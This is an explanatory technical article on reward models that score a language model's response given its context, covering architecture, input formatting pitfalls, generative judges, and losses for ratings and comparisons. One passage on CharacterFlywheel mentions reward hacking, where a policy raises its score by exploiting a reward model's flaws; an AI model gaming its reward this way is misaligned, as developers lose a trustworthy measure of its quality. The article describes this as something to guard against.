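# Reward models that score a response given its context

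## What a reward model is and what it conditions on

A reward model is a neural network that scores the quality of a language model's output with a single number. Developers use the score to train a language model or to choose among several answers a model has already written. An answer's quality usually depends on what it responds to, so the network needs the question, conversation or source document as well as the answer.

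In a thread titled *Scalar Reward Model* on the forum run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and the software for training them, a user described texts made up of a context and a response, each with a score of 0, 1 or 2 for how well the response suited the context. The user asked whether an ordinary text classifier was the right tool or whether something called a "conditional reward model" existed for this purpose. The only reply was a single line saying that text classification looked fine.

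That reply is correct, if short. The standard reward model already scores a response given its context. *Reward Auditor* (2025), a study of how well reward models perform when their inputs change, describes the usual design as a text classifier that takes the prompt and the response as one sequence and returns one score. So the forum user does not need a special kind of network, but still has to decide which text goes into the context and whether to train on the ratings as they stand or turn them into comparisons. The user also has to check whether the trained network uses the context, because including it in the input does not guarantee that.

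### Context, response, score

A reward model maps a context x and a response y to one number, r(x, y). The response is the text being scored. The context is everything else the score may depend on, such as the user's prompt, earlier turns of the conversation, documents, standing instructions, and written criteria. The language model that writes the responses is called the policy, a reinforcement learning term for the rule an agent uses to pick its actions.

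*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) was one of the early applications of this form to language models. In its example, x is an article of up to 1,000 words and y is a 100-word summary. The reward function takes both arguments because the same text y could be an excellent summary of one article and a worthless summary of another.

*Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026) gives the usual criterion for a correct score: for a given prompt x, r(x, y) > r(x, y′) should mean that the people who supplied the training judgements are more likely to prefer y to y′. This criterion covers only responses to the same prompt, not comparisons across prompts. It also means that a "good" response is one that those particular people, with the instructions they had, would favour. The same paper adds that developers usually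 start from a large language model instead of training a scorer from scratch because a useful score requires an understanding of the prompt and of whether the response is appropriate to it.

Some newer systems, called generative reward models, write a critique of the candidate responses and then name the better one, instead of returning a number. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) describes them as more accurate and robust than scalar models, but also reports that 20 to 30% of their correct verdicts came with a flawed critique. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, says instead that generative models tend to be less accurate than ordinary reward models on tests built for reward models. The speed advantage of scalar models is less disputed. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, counts reward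 models among the networks that return a decision in one pass or a few, without generating text token by token. This speed matters when training requires a score for every response the policy writes. From here on, "reward model" means the kind that returns a number.

### Where the reward model sits in training

Most reward models are built for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a procedure for turning a language model that only continues text into one that does what its users ask. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the three-step version that later work usually takes as its reference. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues applied it to OpenAI's GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT.

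The first step is supervised fine-tuning. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations of good responses, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. The resulting policy answers requests passably but has learned only from examples of what to do.

For each of about 33,000 prompts, the fine-tuned models produced several responses, and a contractor ranked four to nine of them from best to worst. The researchers then trained the reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number, to give higher numbers to responses that the contractors ranked higher. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters throughout, even for the policy with 175 billion, partly to save computation and partly because training a reward model of that size could be unstable.

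In the last step, policy optimisation, human labels drop out. The policy receives one of about 31,000 further prompts and writes a response, the reward model scores the pair, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (proximal policy optimisation, or PPO) adjusts the policy towards responses with higher scores. Each prompt is a self-contained episode: one response, one score, end. The researchers also subtract a penalty when the policy drifts from the model it started as, so the quantity it maximises is

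R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / ρ(y | x)]

where π is the policy in training, ρ is the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. (This is the notation of Ziegler and colleagues; the InstructGPT objective has the same core.) The average of the penalty term is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another.

Contractors preferred the responses of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT trained with this procedure to those of the original GPT-3, which has more than 100 times as many parameters.

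The context enters this pipeline through both the labelling and the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues asked contractors to infer what the writer of each prompt wanted and to skip prompts where the task was very unclear, so the rankings reflect how well each response fits the prompt, as far as the contractors could guess what the writer wanted. The reward model then has to reproduce those judgements for responses that no human has ranked. In a separate experiment, reward models predicted the choices of the contractors they had learned from 72.4% of the time, and the choices of other contractors 69.6% of the time. The contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so the reward models probably could not have done much better.

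### Scorers that receive only the text

By contrast, a scorer s(y) takes only the response as input, so it must give the same response the same score after every question. Suppose the response is "About 330 metres." It should score 2 after "How tall is the Eiffel Tower?" and 0 after "How deep is the Mariana Trench?" If the two records are equally common in the training data, the score that minimizes squared error is 1, which is wrong in both cases.

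A text-only scorer has the same problem when it compares two responses. A second response, "About 11 kilometres", is right for the trench and wrong for the tower. The scorer ranks the two responses in the same order for both questions, so it gets exactly one question right, which is the accuracy expected from random guessing.

In RLHF, a reward model that ignored the context would also damage the policy. The optimal policy for the penalised objective above gives each response a probability proportional to ρ(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / β). If s(y) replaces r(x, y), the policy depends on the context only through ρ, the starting model, so only the penalty keeps responses relevant to the prompt. If the penalty is weak enough, the policy gives the same high-scoring text to every prompt.

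Ziegler and colleagues deliberately used a reward of roughly this kind. They trained a classifier to tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones, and used its output as the reward for continuing passages from novels. The classifier received the passage and the continuation together, and the paper writes its score as r(x, y), but the score measured only how positive the text sounded. A function can therefore take x as an argument and hardly depend on whether y suits it. Ziegler and colleagues point out that optimising this reward without the penalty would produce incoherent text. Even when they replaced the classifier with human judges, they asked the judges about style and relied on the penalty to keep the continuations coherent and on topic. People still preferred the policy trained on human comparisons to the one trained on the classifier 77% of the time. Neither reward was meant to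 measure how well a continuation fits its passage, so that figure probably reflects several differences between them.

How much a text-only scorer loses in practice depends on the label. A toxicity classifier, which estimates whether a comment is rude or likely to drive people out of a discussion, loses little because most rude comments are rude wherever they appear. Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020), in *Toxicity Detection*, gave 250 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages to two groups of annotators, one of which also saw the discussion title and the previous comment. Context changed the verdict for 13 comments (5.2%), of which nine became toxic and four stopped being toxic. A comment like "Great argument!" is praise on its own but may well be sarcasm after a message that calls someone stupid. The researchers then trained classifiers on 20,000 comments and found no evidence that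 access to the previous comment improved them.

A follow-up by the same group, *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (2021), has a more convincing explanation for this result than that context isn't worth using. Comments whose label depends on context are so rare in ordinary toxicity data that a classifier can improve on all of them and its test score will barely change. Any benefit may show up only on a subset chosen for sensitivity to context.

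The forum user's data should lie at the other extreme, because its labels are defined by how well the response matches the context, but this depends on where the bad responses come from. If the responses scored 0 are mostly garbled or cut off, a scorer given only the response text will identify them too.

*RMGAP* (2026) is a benchmark that tests whether a reward model takes the prompt into account. Each item has four responses in different styles, and for each response a language model writes a prompt that makes it the best of the four. In one item about the meaning of "armed robbery", a terse, formal response goes with a request for a precise legal definition, and a long, chatty one goes with a request for an explanation to use at a community safety workshop for teenagers. A scorer that saw only the responses would rank the same one first under all four prompts and be right once. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B,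 an open reward model, averaged about 70% on the benchmark, ranging from 66% on reasoning prompts to 73% on safety prompts. This suggests that it does use the prompt, but it still chooses wrongly in many cases where the prompt states what the user wants.

### What people mean by "conditional reward model"

The phrase the forum user tried has no settled meaning. Researchers and developers use it, or close variants, for at least four things.

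| Meaning | What the context contains | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | The prompt and any earlier turns | One number for the whole response |
| One model steered by system prompts | The above, plus an instruction that marks the domain or the kind of preference | One number, which changes with the instruction |
| Model conditioned on criteria or a user profile | The prompt, plus a written criterion, a scenario or a description of the user | One number for quality by that criterion or for that user |
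| Step-conditional model | The question and the earlier steps of the reasoning | A probability for each step, given that the earlier steps were correct |

In the loosest usage, every r(x, y) is conditional. Lambert writes the score as r(x, y) in one place and as r(y | x) in another, and calls the latter a conditional score. The bar comes from probability theory, where p(y | x) is the probability of y once x is known. Here it means only that x is fixed while responses vary. Unlike a probability, a reward can be negative, and the rewards of all possible responses to a prompt need not sum to any particular value.

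Some developers reserve the name for a single reward model that serves several domains with conflicting preferences, such as poetry and computer code. They put a different system prompt (a standing instruction) before the conversation for each domain. The alternative is to train and maintain a separate reward model for each kind of preference.

A prompt rarely determines what a good response would be. The better answer to a medical question may depend on whether the person asking is a doctor, and the better answer to an etiquette question may depend on where that person lives. In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) note that without such information, human annotators typically agree on the better of two responses only about 65% of the time. Their "context-aware reward model" therefore scores y given the pair (x, z), where z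 is an added criterion, scenario or user profile.

Mathematically, z is just more context. In practice, the user normally supplies x, but someone has to write or infer z. Pitis and colleagues found that existing models generally benefit from the added context but sometimes fail to take full account of it.

The remaining usage comes from reasoning tasks, where a response is a chain of steps towards an answer that is either right or wrong. In *Linking Process to Outcome*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025) use the name Conditional Reward Modeling for a method that estimates, at each step, the probability that the reasoning goes wrong there, given that it was sound up to that point. They present it as a remedy for step-scoring models that judge each step in isolation. This is a little unfair to the older models, at least as Lambert defines them, because their score for a step already depends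 on the prompt and all the steps before it. The new method takes much the same input but predicts a different quantity, so it needs different labels, namely whether the final answer is correct and, if not, the position of the first wrong step. A dataset of whole responses marked 0, 1 or 2 does not contain that position, so the forum user would have to relabel the data to train this kind of model.

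## Turning a context and a response into one score

A standard reward model is a language model with a different last layer. An ordinary language model's last layer turns the network's internal state into a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). A reward model replaces that layer with a much smaller one that has a single output. Lambert notes that developers usually build reward models with the sequence-classification class in Hugging Face's Transformers library.

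### From messages to tokens

The software usually receives a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role such as system, user or assistant. The response is the final assistant message. A chat template turns the list into one string, inserting markers that show each turn's role, start and end. A tokenizer then cuts the string into tokens and replaces each one with an integer.

Dou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in the Context*, write the input sequence as a start marker, the context, an end marker, the response and another end marker. A model built for a single task can use plain labels instead of chat roles. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, rebuilt an early OpenAI system for summarising Reddit posts. Their template contains the forum name, the title, the post, the label "TL;DR:" and the summary. The prompt ends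 at the colon, and the space after it belongs to the summary. Many tokenizers assign different integers to the same word with and without a space in front, so a misplaced space changes the input.

### From tokens to a number

The network is usually a decoder-only transformer, the design behind most current language models. It keeps one vector for each token and updates all the vectors in every layer. The update uses attention, which adds to each vector a weighted mixture of information from its own position and earlier ones. Attention excludes later positions because the model learned to predict text from left to right. Only the last token's vector can therefore draw on the whole context and the whole response.

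A position's vector after the final layer is its hidden state. The scalar head takes the hidden state h of the last real token, multiplies each of its d numbers by a learned weight, and adds up the results:

r(x, y) = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b

Suppose the context is "How tall is the Eiffel Tower?" and the response is "About 330 metres." With a simple tokenizer this makes 14 tokens: a start marker, seven tokens for the question, an end marker, four for the answer, and a final end marker. Suppose also that hidden states have only four numbers, and that the one at position 14 is (0.8, −1.2, 0.5, 2.0). If the head has weights (1.5, 0.5, −1.0, 0.6) and b = 0.1, the score is

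1.2 − 0.6 − 0.5 + 1.2 + 0.1 = 1.4

Now replace the question with "How deep is the Mariana Trench?" The five tokens from "About" to the final end marker stay the same, and so does the head. But attention brings different information to the last position, where the hidden state might now be (−0.9, 0.4, 1.1, 0.3). The score becomes

−1.35 + 0.2 − 1.1 + 0.18 + 0.1 = −1.97

In a real model the hidden state is much longer (4,096 numbers in Llama-3.1-8B, for example), but the arithmetic is the same.

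The context should come before the response because of the left-to-right rule. With the context first, the vectors of the response tokens can reflect how well they fit the question. If the response came first, the last token could still draw on both parts, but the vectors for "330 metres" would be identical for the tower and the trench, and the network would have to do all the matching in the tokens that follow. Putting the context first also matches the text the language model learned from, where answers usually follow questions. It saves computation too, because later tokens can't change the context's vectors, so the software can compute them once and reuse them for every response to that context.

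The last token can carry information about both the context and the response, but it carries the information needed for scoring only after training. Huang and colleagues start from the fine-tuned language model and give the head random weights, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1/√(d + 1), or about 0.016 when d is 4,096. The training loss depends only on the score at the end marker, so training adjusts the head and all the layers below it until that position holds the necessary information. After training, they set the bias b so that human-written reference summaries score 0 on average, which shifts every score by the same amount and doesn't change any ranking.

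### Encoding the two texts together or apart

The design described so far is joint encoding, in which the context and response pass through the network as one sequence. With separate encoding, the network turns each text into its own vector, and the score is the dot product of the two vectors. The score still depends on the context, but the network has to compress the context into one vector without any information about the response, so that vector has to hold every detail that a response might get wrong.

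Humeau, Shuster and colleagues (2019), in *Poly-encoders*, compared the two designs on choosing the next line of a conversation. In one task, ConvAI2, the model receives a dialogue and a short description of the speaker, and has to pick the real next line from a set that also contains 19 random lines from the same dataset. The researchers also proposed a compromise, the poly-encoder, which stores each candidate as one vector but represents the context with up to 360 vectors. The candidate's vector then determines the weight of each context vector.

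| Design | Correct choices, ConvAI2 | Time for 1,000 candidates | Time for 100,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate encoding | 84.8% | 19 ms | 22 ms |
| Poly-encoder, 360 context vectors | 86.8% | 57 ms | 88 ms |
| Joint encoding | 87.9% | 2.6 s | about 266 s (estimated) |

Separate encoding is so fast because the software can compute the vectors of known candidates once and store them. In RLHF, the policy keeps writing new responses, and each one needs a pass through the network with either design. The speed advantage mostly disappears, which leaves little reason to accept the lower accuracy. Separate encoding makes sense for a fixed library of replies, such as 100,000 prepared answers for customer support. A joint model can then rescore the few dozen highest-scoring replies.

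The accuracy gap in the table is only about three points, and changing the pre-training data made as much difference. Pre-training on Reddit conversations raised the separate encoder from 81.7% to 84.8%, which matches the joint encoder without Reddit pre-training. Random lines are easy to reject because most are off topic, so the gap might well be larger for candidates that differ in one important detail, as they usually do for a reward model. These were also 12-layer networks from 2019, so the exact figures are a poor guide to current models.

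### One score at the end or one at every token

The network computes a hidden state at every position, so a developer could apply the head to all of them with almost no extra computation. Huang and colleagues reported the resulting scores for one summary. The score was −4.87 at the first token and stayed negative until the question mark that closed the text, where it was 0.24. At the end marker it was 0.65. Training used only the score at the end marker, so the other scores are by-products and don't show that the summary improves towards the end. The researchers found that these other scores were almost always negative, whatever the response.

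Useful scores at every token require a different training target. Lambert describes outcome reward models, mostly for mathematics, in which each response token receives the whole answer's label, "correct" or "incorrect". The output at each token then estimates the probability that the answer will be correct, given the text so far. The researchers who introduced this design, along with the GSM8K set of school mathematics problems, thought it would encourage the model to judge the reasoning throughout. It could also let a developer abandon a failing attempt early.

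The disadvantage is noise, because the first words of a right and a wrong solution are often the same yet get opposite labels. The developer also has to combine many numbers into one, for example by averaging the raw outputs and applying the logistic function to the average. When people have judged how well whole responses suit the context, as in the forum user's data, one score at the end is simpler and matches what the labels mean.

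Reinforcement learning offers an argument for token-level scores too. *DPO Meets PPO* (2024) points out that PPO was designed for tasks with a reward at each step, whereas typical RLHF code assigns the reward model's score to the last token and gives the others only the penalty for drifting from the starting model. It proposes a learned reward for each token instead. However, PPO already trains a second network, the value model, to predict the eventual reward from each position, so a single score at the end still gives earlier tokens an indirect training signal. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) describes the value model as typically having the same architecture as the reward model, with a head that works on any response token. Huang and colleagues start it from a copy of the reward model.

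### A scalar head or a judge that writes its verdict

Generative reward models, or judges, keep the language model's original output layer. The prompt contains instructions, the context and one or more responses. The model often writes several hundred tokens of reasoning before its verdict.

*RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares both kinds at NVIDIA. Two of its models receive the context, the response and a written principle, such as "accuracy of information", and answer whether the response satisfies the principle. The score is log p(Yes) − log p(No). One of these models answers immediately, and the other reasons first. The third model in the table is an ordinary reward model trained on preference pairs from similar data. RM-Bench and JudgeBench mainly test whether a model can identify the correct response, while PrincipleBench also covers qualities such as clarity, relevance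 and lack of repetition.

| Model | Time per task | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | PrincipleBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | under 0.1 s | 78.5 | 68.9 | 89.5 |
| Yes/No score, no reasoning | under 0.1 s | 83.6 | 76.3 | 91.6 |
| Yes/No score after reasoning | over 10 s | 86.2 | 81.4 | 83.8 |

The score in the middle row, log p(Yes) − log p(No), is the output of a linear head. A language model computes a token's log-probability as the dot product of the hidden state h with that token's weights, minus a term that is the same for all tokens. Subtracting the two log-probabilities cancels that term and leaves the dot product of h with the difference between the Yes and No weights. The head's weights therefore come from the pretrained model instead of a random draw.

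Reasoning helped on the two tests of correctness and hurt on the third. Wang, Zeng and colleagues suggest that judges focus on correctness at the expense of other qualities because they usually start from models trained to reason about mathematics and code. That would explain some of the disagreement about whether judges are more accurate than scalar models. *RM-R1* (2025) claims to be the first work with a fully open recipe to show judges beating scalar models on public benchmarks. In the NVIDIA comparison, its 32-billion-parameter judge beat all four scalar models on RM-Bench, with a score of 83.9, but scored below all of them on JudgeBench, with 66.0.

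The table doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, though. The judge was trained from Qwen3-32B, while the Yes/No model, which doesn't reason, was trained from Llama-3.3-70B. Both also received the principle that best suited each part of the test. When the researchers gave the Yes/No model a single principle for every part, its scores fell to 81.9 on RM-Bench and 70.9 on JudgeBench, much closer to the ordinary reward model's scores.

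Judges that compare two responses in one prompt are also sensitive to the order of the responses. Another judge in the study, RewardAnything-8B, was right on 77.1% of JudgeBench items when the better response came first and on 65.1% when it came second. A scalar model scores each response in a separate pass, so order can't affect the scores.

A judge that ranks responses better is also not necessarily a better source of rewards. In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a scalar model and a judge from the same 3-billion-parameter model on the same 40,500 preference pairs. The judge was clearly better at ranking responses. They then used each one to train a policy. The judge's reward was the probability it gave to the verdict that the new response beat a reference response. The policy's score on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of open-ended requests, rose from 27.4% to 30.5% with the scalar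 model and to 31.4% with the judge.

They attribute the small gain to that probability. Once a judge has written out its reasoning, the verdict is nearly certain, so the probability is close to 0 or 1 and no longer distinguishes a slightly better response from a much better one. When they instead compared the sampled responses with one another and rewarded each for its number of wins, the policy reached 36.4%. That gain is substantial, but the judge had an advantage because it was also trained on the annotators' written explanations, which the scalar model never received. Counting wins also takes more computation, since comparing every pair among 16 responses requires 120 judgements, while a scalar model needs 16 passes.

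Estimates of the extra time and computation a judge needs vary widely. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, cites one study in which a scalar model took 18.7 seconds for 1,000 samples and a judge took 92.5, and another comparison in which the scalar model produced one output token and the judge about 900. *RM-R1* argues that a training system can avoid much of the delay by having the policy write its next batch of responses while the judge works on the current one. This does not reduce the amount of computation.

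Developers can also use extra computation to run a judge several times and combine its verdicts, since its reasoning can differ each time. Most scalar models gain nothing from repeated runs because, as *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) notes, they return the same number each time they score the same input.

A scalar head is preferable when the model has to score many responses, as in reinforcement learning, or when the quality being scored is apparent without reasoning. A judge is worth the extra computation when the answer needs step-by-step checking, or when people need to read the reasons for a decision. The survey suggests using both, with a scalar model to filter the candidates and a judge for the uncertain or important cases. The forum user has single ratings with no explanations, so it is natural to start with a scalar head.

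### Mistakes that change the score without an error message

The head returns a number for any vector it receives. If the software prepares the input wrongly or reads the wrong position, the program still runs and the score still looks plausible.

Code that assumes padding is on the right can read the score at the wrong token when the padding is on the left. Software scores records in batches of equal-length rows, filling the shorter rows with padding tokens. Huang and colleagues pad on the right when they train the reward model, and take the score just before the first padding token. Lambert's example code counts the real tokens and subtracts one, which gives the same position when numbering starts at 0. But a policy that generates text in batches needs its prompts padded on the left, and this formula fails on rows that come straight from it. For example, a 10-token record in a row of 16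 ends at position 9 with right padding. With left padding, it fills positions 6 to 15, so position 9 holds its fourth token, which is probably in the middle of the question.

If padding is handled incorrectly, a record's score can change when it is batched with longer texts. This can be checked by scoring a record alone and then with a much longer one. Rounding normally causes some difference, but it should be tiny. When Huang and colleagues handled both kinds of padding correctly, the average score of their largest model differed by about 0.0005.

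They also advise against the common practice of using the end marker as the padding token. A search for the first padding token then stops at the real end marker, and the score comes from the token before it. In the summary quoted earlier, the score would be 0.24 instead of 0.65. In the format that Dou and colleagues describe, an end marker also follows the context, so the search would stop there and the score would come from the last token of the question. That position can't receive any information from the response, so every response to the question would get the same score.

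A reward model's scores may not mean the same thing if the input lacks the template markers it was trained with or has them in different places. This can happen when a developer joins the question and answer with a line break instead of using the template, or when both the template and the tokenizer add a start marker. Some templates can also append a marker that opens a new assistant turn. That marker is useful for generating text, but in a reward model it puts an untrained token at the position where the head computes the score.

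A template error can also occur when the policy comes from a different model family than the reward model. The reward model's tokenizer may treat the policy's markers as ordinary text, so the developer has to recover the plain messages and apply the reward model's own template. The error is hard to notice because it may shift all scores by a similar amount and leave most rankings intact. The clearest sign is lower accuracy on the validation pairs with the scoring code than with the training code. Comparing the token IDs that the two programs produce for one record usually reveals the cause.

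**A missing end marker.** Developers usually cap the length of the policy's responses, and a response that hits the cap stops without an end marker. The head then computes the score from the hidden state of an ordinary word, where it was never trained to give a meaningful score. Lambert warns that frequent cut-offs make scores unpredictable. Signs of this problem are responses that often reach the cap and unfinished responses whose scores are unrelated to their quality.

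The usual remedy is to score only responses that end properly and give the rest a fixed low reward. Huang and colleagues use −1, and *Unpacking DPO and PPO* gives −10 as an example. The fixed reward has to be lower than the scores of finished responses, so the right value depends on the reward model's range. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, a complete summary scored −3.4, so an unfinished one given −1 would receive the higher reward.

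Every model has a maximum input length, and software often enforces it by keeping the first tokens and dropping the rest. This is a problem for a reward model because the response and its end marker come last. If the context alone fills the limit, the whole response is dropped, and all responses to that context get the same score. If only part of the response is dropped, the score is read from an ordinary word instead of the end marker. A plot of scores or accuracy against input length will often show a sudden change at the limit.

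Cutting from the start keeps the response but can remove the system prompt or the document the answer depends on. This loss is harder to detect from average accuracy. Dou and colleagues removed the first 90% of the context in one common dialogue dataset, and accuracy fell by only about 3.5 points. Scoring long records separately is more likely to reveal the problem.

It is safer to decide what to cut before tokenizing the full sequence. Huang and colleagues limit the prompt to 512 tokens. If it is longer, they remove the last paragraph of the post but keep the title and the closing "TL;DR:", which shortened one example from 519 tokens to 449. In a conversation, the equivalent is to drop whole turns from the middle and keep the system prompt, the latest question and the complete response. If the response alone exceeds the limit, rejecting the record is better than scoring a fragment.

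## Choosing between ratings and comparisons

The meaning of a reward model's score depends on its training labels. A rating labels one response on an absolute scale, such as the forum user's 0, 1 or 2, and trains the network to predict a level of quality. A comparison records which of two responses to the same context is better, and trains the network only to score that response higher than the other.

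### The loss for a preference pair

Most reward models that learn from comparisons use the Bradley-Terry model, which carries the names of the two statisticians who published it in 1952. In Lambert's account, every item has a hidden strength p, and a judge who compares items i and j prefers i with probability

P(i beats j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

An item with three times the strength of its rival therefore wins three comparisons in four. Strengths have to be positive, whereas a network's output can be any number, so developers set p = exp(r), where r is the score. For two responses y₁ and y₂ to a context x, dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by the strength of y₁ gives

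P(y₁ beats y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)])) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. Training looks for the weights that make the annotators' actual choices most probable. This amounts to minimising the average of the following loss over all pairs, where y⁺ is the response the annotator preferred and y⁻ is the other one:

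L = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

Suppose the preferred response scores 2.0 and the other scores 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the model assigns the annotator's choice a probability of σ(1.5) = 0.818, and the loss is −log 0.818 = 0.201. If the annotator had preferred the other response, the probability would be 0.182 and the loss 1.70. Adding 10 to both scores makes them 12.0 and 10.5 but doesn't change the difference, the probability or the loss.

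A small increase in the preferred score lowers the loss at a rate of 0.182 (one minus the probability), and a small decrease in the other score lowers it at the same rate. Each training step therefore pushes the two scores apart with equal force. The push weakens as the gap grows but never reaches zero, so the network can keep lowering its loss on pairs it already ranks correctly. This may partly explain why reward models overfit quickly. Lambert notes that developers usually train them for only one pass through the data.

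A model trained on pairs still scores each response in a separate pass. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* calls such a model pointwise, and one that takes both responses at once and picks the better one pairwise. These terms describe the output, so a pointwise model can learn from either ratings or comparisons. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes repeatedly improving chat models in a live product, uses one reward model of each kind, both built from Llama 3.1 70B. The pointwise model uses the loss above, and its scores guide the reinforcement learning. For evaluation, the developers calculate win rates with both models, partly to guard against reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score by exploiting the reward model's flaws.

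### What comparisons leave undetermined

Any score can be split into three parts:

r(x, y) = g(x) + f(y) + h(x, y)

The context offset g(x) is the same for every response to a context. The term f(y) is the quality a response has in any context, such as correct spelling, and h(x, y) is how well the response suits this particular context. The split is unique if g is the context's average score over all responses, f is the average amount, across contexts, by which a response's score exceeds g, and h is the remainder.

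In the earlier example of the Eiffel Tower and the Mariana Trench, each answer deserves a 2 for one question and a 0 for the other. The ratings in each context average 1, so g is 1 for both. Neither response is better on average, so f is 0 for both. All the useful information is in h, which is +1 for a correct match and −1 for a wrong one.

Subtracting the scores of two responses to the same context gives

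r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = f(y₁) − f(y₂) + h(x, y₁) − h(x, y₂)

The offset g cancels, so the labels contain no information about it, however many comparisons the annotators make within contexts. The trained network still has some value of g for each context, but that value is a by-product of the starting weights and of what the network learned about f and h. This doesn't matter when ranking responses to one question, but it is a problem when comparing scores across questions.

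The same equation shows that a reward model needs h to rank responses correctly only when the context changes which response wins. If the better response of each pair would also win in every other context, f alone can get all the comparisons right. h can also change how confident the prediction is, but that doesn't affect the ranking. Ordinary preference data rarely contain the same two responses under two contexts, so a large enough network could in principle fit them all with f by memorising which responses won. Preference reversals rule this out because they repeat the same two responses in a context where the other one wins.

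### Losses for ratings

The simplest loss for ratings is the squared error, (r(x, y) − label)². The score that minimises it is the average label for that input, so if annotators are equally likely to give a response 1 or 2, the best prediction is 1.5. If the labels are 0 for "unsuitable", 1 for "partly suitable" and 2 for "suitable", squared error treats the two steps between them as equal, though the annotators may not have meant them to be.

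A classifier avoids that assumption by giving each label its own output. Lambert's example code for scoring reasoning steps has three outputs, for incorrect, neutral and correct steps. The network turns the outputs into probabilities, and the loss is −log of the probability of the true label. To get one number for a response, the developer can take the expected label. For example, probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 for the labels 0, 1 and 2 give 0.3 + 1.2 = 1.5. The disadvantage is that the loss ignores the order of the labels. If the true label is 2, the loss is the same whether the remaining probability is on 1 or on 0.

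Ordinal regression uses the order of the labels without assuming fixed distances between them. The network produces a single score s, and training also fits two thresholds, t₁ < t₂. The probability of a label of at least 1 is σ(s − t₁), and the probability of a 2 is σ(s − t₂). With s = 1.4, t₁ = −0.5 and t₂ = 1.0, these are 0.870 and 0.599, so the labels 0, 1 and 2 have probabilities of 0.130, 0.271 and 0.599. This suits the forum user's labels well, because s can serve directly as the reward and the thresholds mark the boundaries between labels.

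For labels that are only correct or incorrect, the usual loss is binary cross-entropy. The probability of "correct" is σ(r(x, y)), and the loss is −log of the probability given to the true label. A score of 1.5 gives a probability of 0.818 and, if the response is correct, a loss of 0.201. These figures match the pair example because the arithmetic is the same, except that the score is compared with zero instead of with another response's score. Adding 10 to the score now changes the loss substantially, so binary labels do constrain g. An incorrect response has a loss of 1.70 with a score of 1.5 and a loss of 11.5 with a score of 11.5.

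Developers can also convert finer ratings into binary labels. For one baseline in *RLBFF*, Wang and colleagues labelled a response "Yes" for helpfulness if all three annotators had called it mostly or perfectly helpful, and "No" if all three had called it slightly helpful or not helpful. A response fit neither label if the annotators were split between these two groups.

### The shortcut that ratings allow

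Because ratings constrain g, a network can lower its loss by learning g and little else. Suppose context A has four responses with labels 2, 2, 2 and 1, and context B has four with labels 0, 0, 1 and 0. The average over all eight is 1, and predicting 1 every time gives a mean squared error of 0.75. Predicting each context's own average, 1.75 for A and 0.25 for B, reduces the error to 0.1875, which explains 75% of the variance in the labels. But the model then gives every response to the same context the same score, so it can't rank them.

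Whether this is a fault depends on why the averages differ. If B is a hard question that language models usually get wrong, a low score for any response to B is a reasonable prediction. If B went to a stricter annotator, the reward model has learned something about the annotator. In either case, the 75% doesn't measure whether the reward model can choose between two responses.

Turning the ratings into pairs removes the shortcut, provided both responses in each pair come from the same context. Each context has four responses, which make 6 pairs, so the two contexts give 12. The response with label 1 loses to the other three in A and beats the other three in B, which gives 6 usable pairs. The other 6 are ties, which the standard Bradley-Terry loss can't use. A model that predicts only context averages gives each usable pair a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.693, the same as a model that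 has learned nothing. If the developer also paired responses from A with responses from B, the offset would no longer cancel, and g would rank most of those pairs correctly.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, study a method that also removes the offset but keeps the ties. It trains the difference between two responses' scores to match the difference between their ratings, again with squared error. A tie counts as a difference of zero, so all 12 pairs contribute. The loss is 0.5 per pair whether a model always predicts 1 or predicts context averages, so learning g does not lower it. The software doesn't have to go through the pairs one by one, because subtracting each context's average error from its individual errors and then squaring gives the same result, apart from a constant factor.

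All of these conversions need at least two responses per context. If the forum user's data has only one response per context, it contains no comparisons, and the only option is regression or classification on the ratings.

### Ratings and comparisons on matched data

Testing which kind of label works better is difficult because datasets with different labels usually also have different prompts and responses. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected both kinds for the same responses. Annotators saw a prompt with two responses and rated each response from 0 to 4 on five qualities, including helpfulness. They then said which response was better and whether it was slightly better, better or much better. They could not declare a tie, though they could reject both responses as invalid.

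The two kinds of label mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.90 between the strength of preference and the difference in helpfulness ratings. But when two responses had the same helpfulness rating, the annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. A five-point scale evidently hides many differences that people notice when they see the responses side by side. A three-point scale like the forum user's probably hides more.

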